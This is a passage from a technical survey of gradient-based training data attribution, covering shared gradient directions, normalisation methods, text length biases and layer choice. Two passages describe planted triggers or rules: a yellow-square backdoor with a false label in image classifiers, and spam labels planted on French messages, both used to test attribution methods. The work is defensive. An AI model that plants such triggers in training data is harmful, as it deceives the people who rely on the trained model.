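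Subtracting the mean can also remove more if the gradients are first scaled to length 1. If the common direction makes up almost all of each gradient in the token example, scaling turns the components along it into −1 at 4% of positions and 1 at the other 96%. Their average is 0.92, so there is now a large mean to subtract. Removing $m$ itself from every gradient is more direct and works whatever the signs are. Preconditioning with the gradients' second-moment matrix also shrinks $m$ regardless of sign, because the matrix averages squares.

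Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, examined a trained image classifier with ten classes. For each image he calculated the loss gradient under every possible label, and he averaged these gradients by class. Subtracting the contribution of the wrong-label averages removed the outliers in the Fisher matrix. The averages for the true labels, which are the loss gradients used in training, were close to zero, and subtracting their contribution had no clear effect. The derivation predicts these results, but they are weak support for it. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly has tiny errors on all of them, so the true-label averages would be near zero even if no signs cancelled.

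In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with the Llama 2 design on simple stories and measured which eigenvectors of the NTK the errors lined up with. Their measure is near 1 when the errors line up with the dominant eigenvectors and near 0 when they line up with the weak ones. It fell by orders of magnitude during training. Small errors alone can't explain this drop, because the measure divides out the overall size of the errors. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that the model fits the dominant patterns first, so no error remains along them. If a dominant eigenvector gives similar numbers to all examples, as the theory of random networks predicts, having no error along it means that positive and negative errors cancel. This cancellation is an inference, because they did not check what their dominant eigenvectors looked like.

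There is also no evidence that loss gradients from unrelated datasets all share a component pointing the same way. Such a component would make their average alignment positive, but *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found an average of −0.001 across 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a task nor an answer format.

### Trained networks

The common directions found with random weights seem to survive training, even though training changes the weights a great deal. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, compared output gradients across images for several image classifiers and datasets. Gradients of the same output had an average cosine of about 0.67, even though many of the images belonged to other classes. The gradients were almost at right angles when the outputs differed. This pattern appeared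 both before and after training. At a cosine of 0.67, the mean gradient makes up about two thirds of a gradient's squared length, more than twice the share in the simple case above.

The theory's condition on average activations also holds in at least one trained language model, Pythia-160m, whose activations are far from averaging to zero. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), a study of methods for finding features in activations, grouped this small model's activations into clusters. It reports an average cosine of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after the mean activation was subtracted from each centre.

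The large eigenvalues may not change much in size either. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) computed the NTK of three image networks before and after training on 1,000 examples, and describes the upper end of the spectrum after training as "not too different" from the initial one.

The kernel as a whole does change, though. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers normally for a number of epochs (passes through the training data), then froze the NTK and continued training with it frozen. Freezing it after three or four epochs gave an error rate at least three times lower than freezing it at the start. After 30 to 90 of the usual 200 epochs, the frozen kernel did about as well as full training. So the kernel picks up useful information from the data early in training. Its eigenvalues can stay about the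 same size while this happens, because their eigenvectors can turn to follow different patterns.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) examines what the top eigenvectors represent after training. It starts with small networks trained on modular addition, which here works like adding hours on a 29-hour clock. Researchers already know that such networks solve the task by representing the numbers as waves of certain frequencies and combining the waves. One of the networks, a one-layer transformer, used two frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, for a total of four features. In its final layer, the top five eigenvectors covered the four features for the sum almost completely, scoring 3.97 out of a possible 4, while random vectors scored 0.14. This match grew during training.

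Lin suggests that the fifth eigenvector is a pattern that is constant across examples, which is the kind of common direction the theory predicts. It sits among the features that the model uses to calculate its answer, so deleting the top five directions to remove it would also delete those features.

The evidence from a real language model is less clear. Lin took 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories and computed the top 25 eigenvectors at each layer of Gemma-3-270M. For each of 14 grammatical features, such as whether the next word is a noun or a past-tense verb, Lin measured how well the best eigenvector separated passages with the feature from those without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the eigenvectors scored 0.99 for nouns and 0.76 for determiners (words such as "the"). They beat a standard analysis of the model's activations on 13 of the 14 features.

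These results are correlations, and Lin did not remove any directions to see what the model would lose. A passage whose only match is grammatical, such as a noun coming next, doesn't help a reader but, like the chess club page, it may have taught the model the pattern behind its answer. Removing dominant directions can therefore make the results look more relevant while discarding examples that shaped the output. Lin points out that influence functions also shrink the leading directions, through the inverse Hessian, so the same risk applies to them.

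Karakida and colleagues also assume that the number of outputs is small compared with the width of the layers, but Gemma-3-270M has 262,144 possible tokens and 640 units in the layer before the output. Each token's score is a weighted sum of those units' outputs, so for the weights in earlier layers, the mean output gradients of all the tokens can span at most 640 directions. That is a small number next to the model's about 270 million weights, but removing 640 directions is a much bigger intervention than removing one.

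### Explanations built from the kernel

If the NTK captures how a network generalises, it should be possible to imitate the network using only the kernel. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested this on image classifiers and on BERT, an older language model. For each pair of examples they added up the dot products of the output gradients, one for each class, and normalised the result so that it works like a cosine. They then trained a simple substitute model, which calculates the score of class $k$ as

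$$s_k(x) = \sum_i W_{k,i}\,\kappa(x, x_i) + b_k,$$

where $\kappa(x,x_i)$ is the kernel similarity between the input and training example $i$, and the weights $W_{k,i}$ are learned. Each term in the sum is that training example's contribution to the score.

The substitutes followed the original networks fairly closely. Engel and colleagues compared the probabilities that each substitute and its original network gave to the correct class. In eight experiments, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.88, where 1 means identical order. For the image classifier ResNet18, the normalised kernel reached 0.776 and the unnormalised one 0.658. Neither version removes the common direction, so a kernel can imitate a network fairly well without removing it.

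A common direction that doesn't interfere with imitating the whole network can still distort the ranking of examples for one query. Suppose it adds the same amount $\beta$ to every similarity. It then adds $\beta\sum_i W_{k,i}$ to the score of class $k$, which is the same for every input, so the learned constant $b_k$ can absorb it. But each example's contribution changes by $\beta W_{k,i}$, so training examples with large weights look important for every query. The weights have the same effect here as the errors do in loss gradients.

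A kernel can reliably find planted training examples even when its rank correlation with the network is low. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and gave all of those images the same false label, so the network learned to give that label to anything with a yellow square. They then flagged a test image as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. The unnormalised kernel did this with precision and recall above 99.9%, although its rank correlation with the network was only 0.34 on clean images and 0.125 on tampered ones. The square and the false label made the tampered images match each other so strongly and specifically that a common gradient direction could not hide the match. Few queries about ordinary text are likely to have such a distinctive source.

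In the ordinary image experiments, the highest-ranked training images contributed little compared with all the others combined, and Engel and colleagues conclude that showing only the top few without the full distribution is "potentially misleading". When thousands of examples each contribute a little, small differences in the common component can decide which of them reach the top ten, and removing those ten might barely change the output.

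## Large gradients and what normalising them repairs

An irrelevant example can also reach the top ten just because its gradient is long. The dot product is the cosine between the two gradients multiplied by both their lengths, and the query gradient's length is the same for every training example. If one example's gradient is 50 times as long as another's, the first example can get the same score with one-fiftieth of the cosine.

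Hanawa and colleagues turned this into a condition. Suppose that $i$ is a suitable example and $j$ is an unsuitable one. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the score of $i$ is at most $\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert$. Example $j$ is therefore certain to outrank $i$ if

$$\lVert g_j\rVert\,\cos(q,j) > \lVert g_i\rVert.$$

If $g_i$ has length 1 and $g_j$ has length 50, a cosine of 0.03 with the query's gradient is enough for example $j$ to have a larger dot product than example $i$, even if $g_i$ points in exactly the same direction as the query's gradient. In practice an even smaller cosine is enough, because the cosine of a suitable example is usually well below 1. The same reasoning applies to influence functions, which become ordinary dot products once each gradient is multiplied by $H^{-1/2}$.

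In a small image classifier that Hanawa and colleagues examined, very few training images had extremely long vectors. The dot product and influence functions selected these images, and selected some of them for test images of many different classes.

A common gradient direction also makes the same examples come up repeatedly, but as proponents of nearly every query. If the query gradients have no common direction, an example with a long gradient will be a strong proponent of some queries and a strong opponent of others.

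### Where long gradients come from

The loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the model's error, so large errors make long gradients. The error on an example's label is 0.01 if the model gives that label a probability of 99%, and 0.99 if the label is wrong and the model gives it only 1%. The gradient in the second case will be roughly 99 times as long if nothing else differs. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) name wrong or unconfident predictions as the most common cause of large gradients. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) measured the gradient length of every training example in trained networks. Mislabelled examples stood out from clean ones, and batch normalisation sharpened the difference.

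Large gradients have another cause in text, where a passage's gradient combines the gradients of all its tokens. A few tokens with very large gradients can dominate the sum, so a garbled string in an otherwise ordinary page could determine which queries the page matches. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) scaled influence functions up to large language models and found them particularly prone to outliers for this reason.

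### Dividing influence by the effect on the whole model

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) proposes a correction to influence functions. It limits how much the whole model may change and looks for the training example that would affect the query most within that limit.

Suppose example $i$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The theory of influence functions then gives the change in the model's weights and in the query's loss:

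$$\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}g_i, \qquad \Delta L(q) \approx -\epsilon\,I(i,q).$$

If the model's weights may move by a distance of at most $\delta$, then $|\epsilon|$ can be at most $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$. The largest possible change in the query's loss is therefore

$$\delta\,\frac{|I(i,q)|}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}.$$

Since $\delta$ is the same for every example, the best example is the one with the most influence relative to how far it moves the weights. Also dividing by the length of the query's gradient doesn't change the order, and it turns the score into the cosine between $g_q$ and $H^{-1}g_i$. Keeping the sign of the score separates proponents from opponents.

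The second version limits the change in the model's losses instead of its weights. It considers the answers that the model itself would give to the training inputs, and limits the average squared change in their losses. Write $F$ for the Fisher matrix of the model's probabilities, which is close to $H$ when the model fits well. The average squared change is then

$$\epsilon^2\,g_i^{\top}F^{-1}F\,F^{-1}g_i = \epsilon^2\,g_i^{\top}F^{-1}g_i = \epsilon^2\,I(i,i),$$

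where $I(i,i)$ is the example's influence on its own loss. The score becomes $I(i,q)/\sqrt{I(i,i)}$. This is also a cosine, but one that measures lengths and angles with the inner product $a^{\top}F^{-1}b$.

Making $g_i$ ten times as long multiplies the top and bottom of either fraction by ten, so neither score changes. The two scores can still differ from each other. In the earlier two-weight model, examples A and B had influence scores of 5.99 and 0.20. Limiting the movement of the weights gives about 3.0 and 1.0, while limiting the change in losses gives 3.0 and 0.1. Training on B moves only the sharply curved weight, where a small movement changes the losses a lot, so the limit on losses is much stricter for B.

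Barshan and colleagues tested RelatIF on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They found the five highest-scoring training images for each of 10,000 test images, making 50,000 selections in all. Influence functions selected only 4,869 distinct images, and RelatIF selected 26,430 (the paper's table lists 26,381 for the first version of RelatIF and 26,550 for the second). The trained model gave an image's own label an average probability of 0.51 for the images influence functions selected and over 0.9 for those RelatIF selected, so RelatIF chose far fewer outliers.

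The difference also appeared in a network that classifies surnames by language. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", influence functions returned Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Nasikan" and "Bakai". RelatIF returned "Gasyukov", "Tzarakov" and other names ending in "kov".

More varied and typical training examples could still be less influential. To test this, Barshan and colleagues also retrained a simple digit classifier without each method's top example for each of 100 test images.

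| Method | Change in the test image's loss | Change in the weights | Change in loss over the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limiting the weights | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, limiting the losses | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Most similar image | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

RelatIF's examples had about 80% as much effect on the test image as those from influence functions, and about a tenth as much on the rest of the model. With standard errors of around 0.0025, the difference in effect on the test image could be due to chance. This is good evidence that normalising can keep most of the causal effect, but only for a simple model and when one example is removed at a time.

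RelatIF needs an extra calculation with the inverse Hessian for every training example. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a variant that needs less computation because it divides the influence by the length of the plain gradient instead. Removing the Hessian from the influence as well leaves the gradient cosine.

### The same-class and same-subclass tests

Hanawa and colleagues compared these scores on six datasets of images, text and tables, using simple and deep models. In each of ten runs per model, they drew 500 test inputs and found the highest-scoring training example for each. The identical class test checks whether that example has the class the model predicted for the test input. The identical subclass test is the one described earlier, in which they randomly merged the original classes into two.

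| Score | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| RelatIF, limiting the losses | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

On a small CIFAR10 network, influence functions had an average success rate of 0.10 on the class test, no better than picking a training image at random, while the cosine averaged 0.99. Hanawa and colleagues therefore recommended the cosine for explaining a prediction by showing similar examples, and it has remained popular. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) again found that influence functions often returned outliers while the cosine returned visually similar images. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate gradient rankings, uses the cosine to avoid giving too much weight to examples with large gradients.

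The near-perfect score on the class test is less impressive than it looks, because examples with the same label tend to have similar errors. Only the label's entry in an error signal is negative, so the error factor can't be negative for two examples with the same label. With three classes, the errors (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.93. If the second example instead has the second label and errors (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), the cosine is −0.79.

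Hanawa and colleagues found that this agreement was essential even in a deep network. So a method could score 1.0 on the class test by returning any training example with the predicted label, without using the input. A photograph of a dog mislabelled as a cat would also count as support for the answer "cat". One simple CIFAR10 model classified only 35% of the test images correctly, yet both the dot product and the cosine scored 1.00 on the class test for that model.

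The subclass test is more demanding. With two merged classes, the errors always have the form $(-e, e)$ or $(e, -e)$, so their cosine is 1 for pairs with the same merged label and −1 for all other pairs. This cosine can't distinguish the original classes, so that information has to come from the rest of the gradient. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that ranking by error agreement alone did about as well as chance.

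How well the gradient cosine works depends heavily on the data. It scored 0.97 on the subclass test for a network that reads handwritten digits, but only 0.43 for the small CIFAR10 network. Someone checking an explanation would probably look at several results, and all of the top ten came from the right original class for 86% of the digits and 1% of the CIFAR10 images. Comparing activations in all layers, without gradients, averaged 0.738 on the single-result test, almost as good as the gradient cosine. But on some datasets the activation rankings were much the same for an untrained network, so they partly reflect the inputs and not what the model learned.

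Neither test involves removing an example and retraining the model. The tests show that normalising makes the results more plausible to a reader, but not that the selected examples influenced the prediction.

### Influence that normalising leaves out

The dot product estimates the whole effect of a training step on the query's loss, while the cosine estimates the effect per unit of distance the weights move. If a surprising example moved the weights a long way in training, that distance does not raise its cosine score.

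Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, showed how this can make explanations worse by planting rules in a collection of text messages. Under one rule, every French message was labelled "spam". They checked that the model had learned each rule, then asked each method to explain predictions that the rule covered. For influence functions, 82% of the messages ranked in the top ten met the rule's condition, compared with only 30% for RelatIF.

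Nematov and colleagues explain that these messages had high losses because the planted labels clashed with their content, so RelatIF treated them as outliers. These outliers were the source of the behaviour. RelatIF was better at finding similar examples, with an average similarity of 0.74 between a test image and its top two results, compared with 0.50 for influence functions. But large gradients can't be the whole explanation, since TracIn doesn't divide by gradient length and reached only 40% on the planted rules.

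Difficult text also seems to matter in ordinary language model training. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how far each example's update moved a model towards its final weights. They divided the examples into five equal groups by how hard the text was to predict. In the middle of training, the hardest group's share of the total contribution rose from about 20% to 25%, while the easiest group's fell to about 15%. These shares are only relative, because they rescaled the contributions at each checkpoint, and they concern the whole model rather than any one answer. Still, the results give a reason not to dismiss every difficult example as noise.

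*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores a training example by the information that would be lost without it. This gives more weight to high-variance examples, about which a model is less certain, whereas cosine similarity gives them less.

The choice depends on who will use the results. Barshan and colleagues argue that a person who wants one prediction explained needs typical, specific examples, while an engineer looking for bad data may want results from both methods. Finding the cause of a strange answer is closer to the engineer's problem, so it makes sense to check the unnormalised ranking as well.

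### Long and short texts

Whether a long text has a large gradient depends on whether the loss averages or sums over its tokens. Suppose each token's gradient has a part that is the same throughout the text, with a squared length of 1, plus independent noise with an average squared length of 100. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of this kind. Averaging over $T$ tokens keeps the constant part and cancels some of the noise, so the squared length is about $1 + 100/T$. The gradient's length is then about 3.3 for ten tokens and 1.05 for a thousand. Summing instead multiplies these lengths by $T$, giving about 33 and 1,049.

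So summing the loss makes long texts score too highly, and averaging it does the same for short ones. As Xia and colleagues point out, this model is only a rough guide, because neighbouring tokens are related and so their noise isn't independent. But it helps sort out conflicting accounts of why researchers normalise. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* uses an averaged loss and justifies normalising on the grounds that long answers would otherwise dominate. Xia and colleagues measured the reverse for averaged losses, with longer answers producing smaller gradients.

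They were choosing data for instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests. They selected the 5% of about 270,000 examples that best matched a few sample questions from a benchmark, then trained a model on the selection. The benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, TydiQA, which requires answering with short passages from texts in several languages, and BBH, which requires written reasoning.

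| Benchmark | Average length, dot product | Average length, cosine | Score, dot product | Score, cosine | Score, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11.3 | 15.1 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| TydiQA | 19.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 52.7 |
| BBH | 19.0 | 101.2 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Randomly chosen examples averaged 105.4 in length. Selecting by dot product gave much shorter examples for all three benchmarks and did worse than random selection on two of them. Selecting by cosine still gave short examples for MMLU, which may be appropriate because its answers are single letters.

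*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) later traced part of this bias to the end of the response. It looks for training examples that make a model less safe, and short responses always topped its ranking when it used unnormalised gradients. The model had learned from mostly long responses, so it gave a low probability to a response ending early. If an improbable end has a loss of 8 and every other token a loss of 1, the average loss of a four-token response is 2.75. A 200-token response that ends at a more probable point might have an average of about 1.

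*LearnAlign* (2025) found the same bias when choosing problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It replaced the gradient's length with a measure based on how often the model already succeeds at each problem. The new measure selected longer responses and gave better results than plain gradient matching. Gradient length can therefore be a poor measure of an example's usefulness, even when some measure of usefulness would help.

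The cosine has its own bias towards short texts. Suppose a page has 100 sentences, and only one states the fact the query is about. If each sentence's gradient has length 1 and they are all at right angles, the page's total gradient has length 10. The query matches only one sentence, so even a perfect match gives the page a cosine of 0.1. A one-sentence text with a cosine of 0.2 would rank above the page, although it matches the query much less well than the page's relevant sentence does. Averaging the loss doesn't help, because it shortens the page's gradient without changing its direction.

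The query's length may matter in a similar way when one selection has to serve several tasks. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used LESS to select training data for seven benchmarks at once. Although LESS uses cosine similarity, benchmarks with shorter answers tended to receive higher influence scores, and the correlation between answer length and score was −0.769 across six of the benchmarks. MMLU had the shortest answers and the highest average influence score. LESS chose more data for MMLU than for any other benchmark, but a model trained on the 10% of the data it selected scored 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 64.9 for random selection.

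Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may bias the gradient's direction as well as its magnitude. This could happen because a long answer, like the page of 100 sentences, mixes many gradients. But there are only six benchmarks, and they differ in much more than answer length. Across individual questions the correlation was only −0.083, and there was no clear negative trend within any benchmark, so answer length is at most part of the explanation.

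The proposed remedy is to rescale the scores so that they have the same average and spread for every query. On its own, this raised the average result by 0.1 to 0.7 points with Llama-3-8B. Rescaling makes scores comparable between queries but doesn't change the ranking within each query, so it can't remove an irrelevant example from the top of that ranking.

### The common direction remains

Normalising also does not remove a common direction, and in the earlier four-column comparison it moved the related example from second place to last. Han and colleagues found that normalising can make little difference in their music models. They measured this by calculating how much of the variation in the scores came from each clip's average score over all the generated pieces.

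| Model | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-S | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| MusicGen-L | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| InspireMusic-Base | 36.0% | 35.9% |
| InspireMusic-1.5B | 40.3% | 40.1% |

Some examples influence almost every output, and earlier researchers had attributed this to their long gradients. Here, the rank correlation between a clip's average score and its gradient length was between −0.06 and 0.15 for these two methods. The clips with high average scores had gradients that pointed along the average direction of the generated pieces' gradients.

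This doesn't contradict the results on image classifiers. Every clip was ten seconds long, so differences in duration could not produce large gradients, and the clips had no class labels that could be wrong. Cosine similarity therefore has little to correct in data like this. It can change most of the top results in a collection with mislabelled examples or texts of very different lengths, without removing a direction the gradients share.

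## Comparing only some of the weights: cancellation and the choice of layer

Normalising rescales the whole gradient, so the comparison still includes every weight, including the biases that nearly every example updates. Another option is to leave some weights out, which researchers often do anyway to save memory, typically by comparing only the last layer's gradients. Yeh and colleagues argue that for text classifiers the last layer is a bad choice and that the first layer, the word embeddings, is much better.

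### Gradients that cancel

Suppose half of 1,000 training examples push a bias up by 1 and the other half push it down by 1. The bias ends where it started, and the model would work just as well without the bias. Yet every example has a gradient of size 1 on it, which adds to or subtracts from every gradient dot product. Yeh and colleagues use the term "cancellation" for large contributions of opposite sign that sum to almost no change in a weight.

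To measure it for a group of weights $W$, they add up the lengths of all the training examples' gradients and divide by the distance the weights actually moved:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \eta_c \sum_i \lVert \nabla_W L(z_i,\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert},$$

where $c$ runs over the checkpoints and $i$ over the training examples. The ratio depends on the number of examples and on the number of steps between checkpoints, so it is only useful for comparing groups of weights within one training run.

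Yeh and colleagues calculated it for a small network that sorts articles from the AG News collection into four topics. The ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the ordinary weights. Only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters outside the embeddings were biases, but their summed gradient length was larger than that of the ordinary weights (about 627,000 against 559,000). They moved much less, by 0.74 compared with 4.37. (Dividing these totals gives ratios about 50 times as large as the published ones, but the biases' ratio is still between six and seven times the other.)

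They then tested whether leaving out the biases improves attribution. For each test article, they removed the top-ranked proponents, retrained the network and recorded the change in its output for the correct class. They repeated this for the opponents. Removing true proponents should lower the output, and removing true opponents should raise it. Leaving out the biases moved the average change, taken over different numbers of removed examples, from −0.036 to −0.065 for proponents and from 0.011 to 0.046 for opponents. The effect of removing proponents therefore almost doubled, although the biases are only 0.5% of the parameters. The paper's text attaches the negative figures to the opponents, but its definitions and its table of results by layer show that the labels are swapped.

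### Similarity by layer

The same network gave the following results for each layer, without biases. The cosines are averages over pairs of test articles.

| Weights compared | Mean gradient cosine | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
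| Third layer | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last layer | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | not given | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Gradients became more alike with depth, and the rankings from the third and last layers were poor. Removing the examples ranked as opponents using the last layer even lowered the output for the correct class. However, the third layer has a higher cancellation ratio than the last, and comparing all the layers worked almost as well as comparing only the first, even though it includes the two layers that gave poor rankings. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim to models in which every layer trains towards a single classification score, and say it may not hold for models that generate text.

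The explanation itself also has a problem, because the rising cosines don't explain the rising ratios. If many gradients of length 1 have an average cosine of $c$, their total length divided by the length of their sum is about $1/\sqrt{c}$. That is 5.3 for a cosine of 0.035 and 2.1 for 0.23, so gradients that are more alike on average should cancel less. Cancellation needs strong similarities of both signs, and these average out to nearly zero, as the gradients of the training examples do at a minimum of the loss. Both sets of measurements can still be correct, since the cosines in the table come from test articles and the ratios from training articles.

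A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that anything cancelled, either. Suppose each of 10,000 examples moves a different weight by 1. The gradient lengths add up to 10,000, but the weights as a group move a distance of only $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The ratio is 100 even though no two examples moved the same weight.

Long gradients may partly explain the last layer's failure. In a test on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, Yeh and colleagues found the same training comment among the 20 strongest proponents or opponents of 39 out of 40 test comments. On average, 49 of the top 100 comments by last-layer score were also in the top 100 by the size of the model's error, compared with 22 by similarity of activations. An abusive message labelled "non-toxic", about a Pontiac minivan, ranked near the top for two unrelated test comments. Normalising the gradients would reduce the advantage of such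 examples, but the deletion tests did not include the gradient cosine.

### Matching texts through their shared words

Yeh and colleagues' own method, TracIn-WE, compares only the gradients of the word embeddings. The dot product is then a sum over the words that the two texts share:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,q) = \sum_{w\,\in\, z\,\cap\, q} \nabla_{\theta_w} L(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_w} L(q,\theta),$$

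where $\theta_w$ is the embedding row of word $w$. Each term is one word's contribution, which is how the method could trace one match to "lazy" and another to "end". The sum no longer has this form in a model with weight tying, because there every text changes every row.

The breakdown can explain matches that look absurd. The two top proponents for one long test comment about a Wikipedia editing dispute were a complaint about a page on François Asselineau and a message that began "Hey Asspro". The word "ass" contributed most. The test comment contains "assimilating", which the model's tokeniser presumably splits into pieces that include "ass". All three comments are labelled "non-toxic", so the two training comments may have taught the model that this piece of a word is not always an insult. That would make them causally relevant, although few readers would choose them as explanations.

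For the main deletion tests, Yeh and colleagues trained small BERT models on 50,000 toxicity comments and 50,000 AG News articles. For each of 40 test comments and 100 test articles, they removed between 10 and 100 proponents or opponents at a time and averaged each result over ten retrained models. They also tested a larger BERT model on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 30 test pairs and up to 5,000 removals. To check whether word matching alone could explain the results, they included a score that multiplies the texts' word overlap, weighted toward rare words, by the agreement between the model's errors. Each cell below gives the change after removing proponents, then after removing opponents.

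| Task and model | Last layer | Word embeddings | Word overlap times error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BERT | −0.013, 0.023 | −0.100, 0.149 | −0.067, 0.063 |
| AG News, BERT | −0.021, 0.028 | −0.166, 0.130 | −0.090, 0.072 |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.006, 0.026 | −0.198, 0.169 | −0.004, 0.005 |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa | 0.001, 0.003 | −0.030, 0.033 | −0.001, 0.006 |

(The MNLI figures for word embeddings come from the version that keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients.)

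The embedding gradients did far better than the last layer in all three BERT tests. The RoBERTa result is less certain because its standard deviations range from 0.014 to 0.022. Word overlap accounts for about half or more of the effect of removing proponents on toxicity and AG News, but for almost none of it on MNLI, where one "not" can reverse the answer.

The method could also help correct mistakes. Yeh and colleagues took 40 comments that the toxicity model had misclassified, removed 50 opponents of the correct answer for each and retrained. This corrected the mistake 73% of the time with embedding gradients and 33% of the time with influence functions on the last layer. Retraining with nothing removed corrected it 30% of the time, so removing the opponents found with the last layer barely helped.

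Texts that share no ordinary words can still match through the start and end tokens, whose gradients depend on the whole text. To test this, Yeh and colleagues ranked only the 5,000 toxicity comments that shared the least vocabulary with each test comment. With the embeddings frozen during training, removing proponents changed the output by −0.018 for TracIn-WE and −0.006 for the last layer. A control version without the start token, the end token and other frequent words changed it by 0.003, which supports the idea that the common tokens link these texts.

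When the embeddings were free to change, as they were in the main tests, no method found influential examples in this restricted set. TracIn-WE's result for proponents was 0.002. Either these comments had little influence or every method missed their influence. If they had little influence, then shared words were one way training comments affected the model, as well as a surface resemblance.

### Testing the cancellation ratio on newer models

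Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested whether the ratio predicts which layers are useful in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They reversed 20% of the labels in eight language tasks and trained four models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then scored the training examples using one group of layers at a time, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained, and measured accuracy on test data. If the scores are good, the removed examples should include many of the mislabeled ones.

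The embeddings had the lowest cancellation ratio in all three models with reported ratios. But the ratio predicted accuracy after filtering poorly, with correlations between −0.4 and 0.3, most close to zero. In Llama-3.2 1B, the ratio fell from 8.4 in the earliest attention layers to 3.1 in the classification head, the final layer that produces the answer. Yet the head gave the worst rankings with all three scoring methods, while the early layers gave the best or second-best, which is the opposite of what we would expect if cancellation were the problem.

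Vitel and Chhabra also give a mathematical counterexample. In its simplest form, one example has a gradient of 1 on some weight and another has −1, so the gradients cancel. But for a query with a gradient of 1 on that weight, the first example scores 1 and the second −1, so the weight still separates them. Such a weight is useful for finding wrong labels, because a mislabeled example often pushes the weight in the opposite direction from a similar, correctly labeled one.

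Contributions that cancel are also still real. If a bias stayed still because 500 examples pushed it up and 500 pushed it down, it would have moved without either group. Removing a single example might move it much less, because the other examples resist the change, as Koh and Liang describe. The plain dot product ignores this resistance, which may be why it does badly on widely shared weights, whether or not their gradients cancel.

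Part of Yeh and colleagues' finding held up. The classification head came last or joint last in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and scoring method. These included all four that used the gradient cosine, which ignores gradient length, so length can't be the whole explanation. With TracIn, later layers generally gave worse results. But in the larger models, early or middle attention layers often did better than the embeddings. For Mistral 7B, the best layers gave accuracies 10 to 15% higher than the worst.

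Even the head's gradients contained useful information. Vitel and Chhabra usually averaged each training example's scores over the whole validation set, which lets a few very large scores dominate. When they instead gave each validation example a limited number of votes against its lowest-scoring training examples, TracIn on Mistral's head rose from 12th to 1st in their ranking of methods.

Unlike Yeh and colleagues' experiment, which looks for the source of one prediction, theirs looks for examples that harm the model overall. It also froze the embeddings, so no example could have influenced the model by changing them. No method beat random removal on Llama, but TracIn on the embeddings tied for first among the layer choices for RoBERTa. These gradients can therefore be a good measure of similarity even when the embeddings don't change.

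### Leaving out the embeddings

Unlike TracIn-WE, several methods for large language models leave out the token embeddings. Chang and colleagues use all the other weights. Yu and colleagues compare only LoRA matrices and keep the embeddings fixed. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* leaves out both the input embeddings and the matrix that scores the next token, so that answers don't match just because they share vocabulary.

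Leaving out the embeddings is correct under the causal standard if they were frozen, because training examples could not have changed them. It is also a sensible control for testing whether gradients reflect anything beyond vocabulary. But if the embeddings were trained, leaving them out also discards some real influence. A passage that mentions Cadillac may have changed the embedding row for "Cadillac" and so affected every later answer about the company. Leaving out the embeddings also doesn't remove all the effects of vocabulary, since the activations and error signals in later layers still depend on the words.

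### Learning how much each layer should count

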